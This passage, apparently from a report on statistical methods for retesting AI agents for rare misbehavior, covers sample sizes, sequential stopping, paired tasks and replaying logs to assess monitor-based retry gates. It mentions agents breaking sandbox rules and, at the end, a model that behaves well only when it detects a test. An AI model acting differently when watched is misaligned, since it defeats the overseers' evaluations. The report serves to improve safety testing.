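| 0.1% | 2,995 | 23,500 | 15,700 |
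| 0.01% | 29,956 | 235,000 | 157,000 |

The last column understates the number of runs needed if the change raised the misbehavior rate. If the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.15%, the developer would need about 78,000 runs per configuration, not 15,700, to have the same chance of showing that the rise was smaller than 0.1 percentage points.

### Retesting many times

A developer that retests after every change will eventually get a false alarm. If it tests 20 harmless changes at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The same happens if it tests a single change for 20 kinds of misbehavior.

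The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 has a false-alarm rate of 0.25% and the overall chance of a false alarm stays below 5%. But the stricter threshold also makes real harm harder to detect. With 23,500 runs per configuration, the chance of detecting a doubling from 0.1% falls from 80% to about 41%. Keeping it at 80% would take about 45,000 runs per configuration.

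Correcting for repeated tests works better with a red-line or non-inferiority test, because these tests limit false passes, and a stricter threshold makes it harder for a bad configuration to pass. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how a developer can spread one error budget over an unlimited series of updates without knowing in advance how many there will be. The k-th test gets a share proportional to 1/k², so from a total budget of 5%, the first test gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. With a red line of 0.1%, the tenth retest would need about 8,100 clean runs and the hundredth about 12,700, compared with 2,995 for a single test that uses the whole 5%.

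This budget controls only the chance of a wrong verdict. Small accepted rises in the misbehavior rate can still add up, which drug researchers call bio-creep, so the developer also needs a fixed baseline or a limit on the total rise.

### Stopping early

Checking results as they arrive can save many runs, but it raises the chance of a false alarm unless the test accounts for the repeated checks. A developer that checks five times at evenly spaced points, and stops at the first difference significant at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) recommend group sequential testing, which clinical trials have used for decades. The developer runs the test in batches and applies the same stricter threshold after each one. With five checks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall false-alarm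 rate at 5%.

The developer can then stop when the model is clearly above or below the red line, when the difference is clearly within the margin, or when a useful answer has become unlikely. On a leaderboard of 206 image-and-text models, Arviv and colleagues cut the cost by 80% by stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points. That margin is too wide for measuring a misbehavior rate of 0.1%. Their method also relies on an approximation that works poorly when a batch contains only one or two bad episodes.

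A running score handles rare events better. Suppose the red line is 1% and the developer expects a true rate near 0.1%. The score starts at 1. Each clean episode multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each bad one multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the developer can check after every episode and stop when it does. With no bad episodes, that takes 332 episodes, slightly more than the 299 of the fixed test. Each bad episode adds about 254 clean ones but doesn't end the test. This kind of score is called an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate language models and also stops at 1/α for an error rate of α.

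Bayesian methods offer another way to stop early. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), Bayesian conclusions remain valid whatever rule ended the test, provided that the tasks come from a well-defined population and run in random order. Random order matters for any early stop, because a developer that runs its easy tasks first may stop before it reaches the hard ones. A Bayesian result also depends on what the developer assumed beforehand. When misbehavior is rare and the test is short, an optimistic assumption can affect the result more than the test data does.

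### Running the same tasks before and after

If a developer runs both configurations on the same tasks, it only needs to compare the tasks on which they behaved differently. Suppose a change keeps every old failure and adds new ones on 1% of tasks, raising the rate from 1% to 2%. If six tasks fail only after the change and none fail only before it, the result is statistically significant, because a change with no effect would produce six differences in the same direction only 3% of the time. The developer needs to run about 800 tasks on both configurations for an 80% chance of seeing six new failures, compared with 2,300 per configuration if it used different tasks for each.

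Reusing the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed only to the extent that the same tasks fail each time. If misbehavior is almost random, so that a task that fails in one run usually succeeds in the next, most old failures will seem to disappear and new ones will replace them. The developer then needs almost as many runs as with separate tasks.

Pairing can also reduce grading work. In tests on more than 700 pairs of old and new models, Balachandran labeled only the cases on which the two models disagreed, and reached a verdict with a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when labeling every case. More than half of the harmless updates passed without any labels, because the models disagreed so rarely that the update could not have made the model much worse. The models were mostly classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Balachandran's guarantees do not cover tests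 in which a judge has to score open-ended output, and most tests of agent misbehavior are of this kind. Two agents almost never write the same text, so the developer would have to grade both episodes to tell whether they agreed.

An average over all tasks may also hide where the change occurred. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) found that updates meant for one subject, such as medicine, could change answers in another, such as law, without lowering average accuracy. It proposes that developers declare in advance which inputs an update should affect, then test for changes elsewhere. The paper studied updates to model weights, but a developer could use the same method when adding a calendar tool.

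### Using tasks that are known to cause trouble

Retesting only on tasks where the model already misbehaves takes far fewer runs, but it leaves the other tasks unchecked. Suppose 2% of an assistant's tasks involve conflicting instructions, and the model misbehaves in 5% of those and almost never elsewhere, for an overall rate of 0.1%. Detecting a doubling of the misbehavior rate takes 23,500 runs per configuration with tasks drawn from ordinary use, and about 430 with only the tasks that involve conflicting instructions.

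The developer can multiply the result by 2% to estimate the overall rate, but only if the other 98% of tasks are still safe. Checking that new failures occur in no more than 0.1% of runs on those tasks takes another 2,995 runs without a failure.

Before trusting a clean screening result, the developer should check that the test can detect misbehavior. Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to have the problem. For a configuration change, the control could be the same model with a system prompt that has caused misbehavior before. Suppose, using Kaur's illustrative numbers, that testers produce misbehavior in 90% of attempts against a bad configuration and 10% against an acceptable one. A single failed attempt then makes a bad configuration nine times less likely relative to an acceptable one, because attempts fail 10% of the time against a bad configuration and 90% against an acceptable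 one. If testers instead succeed in 85% of attempts against an acceptable configuration, a failed attempt changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

An attempt here means a whole campaign, so a tester who sends 100 messages, each based on the model's last reply, has made one attempt. Counting the messages as 100 attempts would greatly overstate the evidence.

### Reusing logs

A developer that keeps detailed logs may be able to retest by rerunning only some of its past episodes. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that ran commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. A second model, the monitor, gave each command a risk score, but at first every command ran regardless of its score. The proposed change was a retry gate, which refuses commands that score above a threshold and lets the agent try something else.

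The method works as follows:

1. The developer states the change, the highest acceptable rate of harm and the lowest acceptable rate of completed tasks. It also decides how to count an episode that the new rule would end early.
2. Software applies the new rule to the recorded scores in each logged episode, step by step, until it reaches the first step where the old and new rules would act differently.
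3. If there is no such step, the episode would have gone the same way, and its recorded outcome stands.
4. If the new rule would end the episode at that step, the developer counts any harm that had already happened and applies the value it chose in advance for the rest.
5. If the new rule would let the agent continue after a refusal, the log has no record of what comes next. Software restores a saved copy of the sandbox from just before that step and runs the rest of the episode under the new rule.

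Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 episodes and used them to assess two retry gates with different thresholds. They counted an episode as harmful if the agent broke one of the sandbox's rules, for example by using the network. A gate would be approved if the data showed a harm rate of at most 25% and a success rate of at least 37%.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate would refuse a command | 1,032 | 2,929 |
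| Possible harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, from the log and the reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate when the gate ran live | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

Of the 7,200 episodes for Gate 2, 4,271 never reached a refusal, and 387 of those were harmful. Another 92 had their first refusal at the last possible step, which left nothing to run, and 23 of those had already caused harm. The remaining 2,837 needed reruns, which produced 730 harmful episodes. The total is 1,140 harmful episodes, or 15.8%.

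Two shortcuts gave worse estimates. Treating each refusal as the end of the episode put Gate 1's harm rate at 24.5%, low enough for approval, although Gate 1 failed in the live runs. Ignoring the gate gave a harm rate of 34.5% for both gates.

The reruns took about half as many calls to the agent as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions reliably, a size the researchers worked out afterward. This comparison leaves out the cost of the log. If the developer had to create the log for this purpose, the live test would have cost less than half as much as the log and reruns together, so the method saves money only for a developer that already has suitable logs.

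Ordinary logs may not be suitable. The researchers saved 16,456 copies of the sandbox, which took up 441 gigabytes, though they calculate that 173 would have been enough. The log also has to record when harm occurred. In a separate test of a gate that ends the episode, 300 episodes showed that the harm rate was at most 6.4%. Without the timing of the harm, the same episodes could show only that the rate was at most 15.9%, because the harm might have come before or after the gate triggered.

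The method also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the new rule. A gate ended 181 of 400 episodes when the prompt announced it, compared with 153 when it didn't. The method failed completely when the model was replaced, since the new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes.

The experiments changed approval rules, not tools or context. A new tool's description appears in the model's input from the first step, so every logged episode could go differently from the start, and the developer would need a full retest. The method might still help with a change that takes effect later. If a company raises an agent's step limit from 50 to 250, episodes that finished within 50 steps would presumably go the same way, and the developer would need to continue only those that reached the old limit. This works only if the agent isn't told its limit, and the experiments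 did not test it.

Their results also cover only harm rates between 3% and 50%, and honest agents from one model family. The live harm rate was higher than the estimate in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. An error of that size didn't matter for a 25% limit but would be too large for a 0.1% limit. More reruns can't fix this if the restored sandbox behaves differently from the real one. If 41% of episodes need reruns and the restored copies can shift the chance of harm by 1 point, the overall estimate could be wrong by 0.41 points.

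### What small or cheap tests cannot show

When misbehavior is very rare, these ways of reducing the number of runs are eventually not enough. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 episodes, a test of 2,100 runs will find no misbehavior 81% of the time, yet an agent that handles 10,000 jobs a day would misbehave about once a day. Kaur calculates that some behaviors may be so rare that no affordable number of clean runs can provide much evidence, and argues that developers should then use other kinds of evidence rather than larger benchmarks.

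Evaluators can study rare outcomes by testing the steps that lead to them. For dangerous tasks that require passing several milestones in order, they have started the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and counted how often it succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the meaning of a result with no successes depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this limit holds for at least 169 attempts in real use. If the agent keeps its progress, it holds for only 10. A change that adds memory or saved files could therefore invalidate the old conclusion even if the agent gets no better at any single step.

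The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than it was in the test. An agent that learns from its failures would break that assumption, and the test can't detect this.

The same problem arises if a model recognizes tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model behaves well only when it detects a test, and a 90% chance that it behaves well everywhere. If the model always detects the test, it would pass 3,000 episodes cleanly in either case, so the probability would still be 10% after a perfect result, and 300,000 episodes would not change it. A positive control doesn't solve this, because a control model that misbehaves openly shows only that the test catches open misbehavior. The developer needs tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, or data from ordinary use itself.
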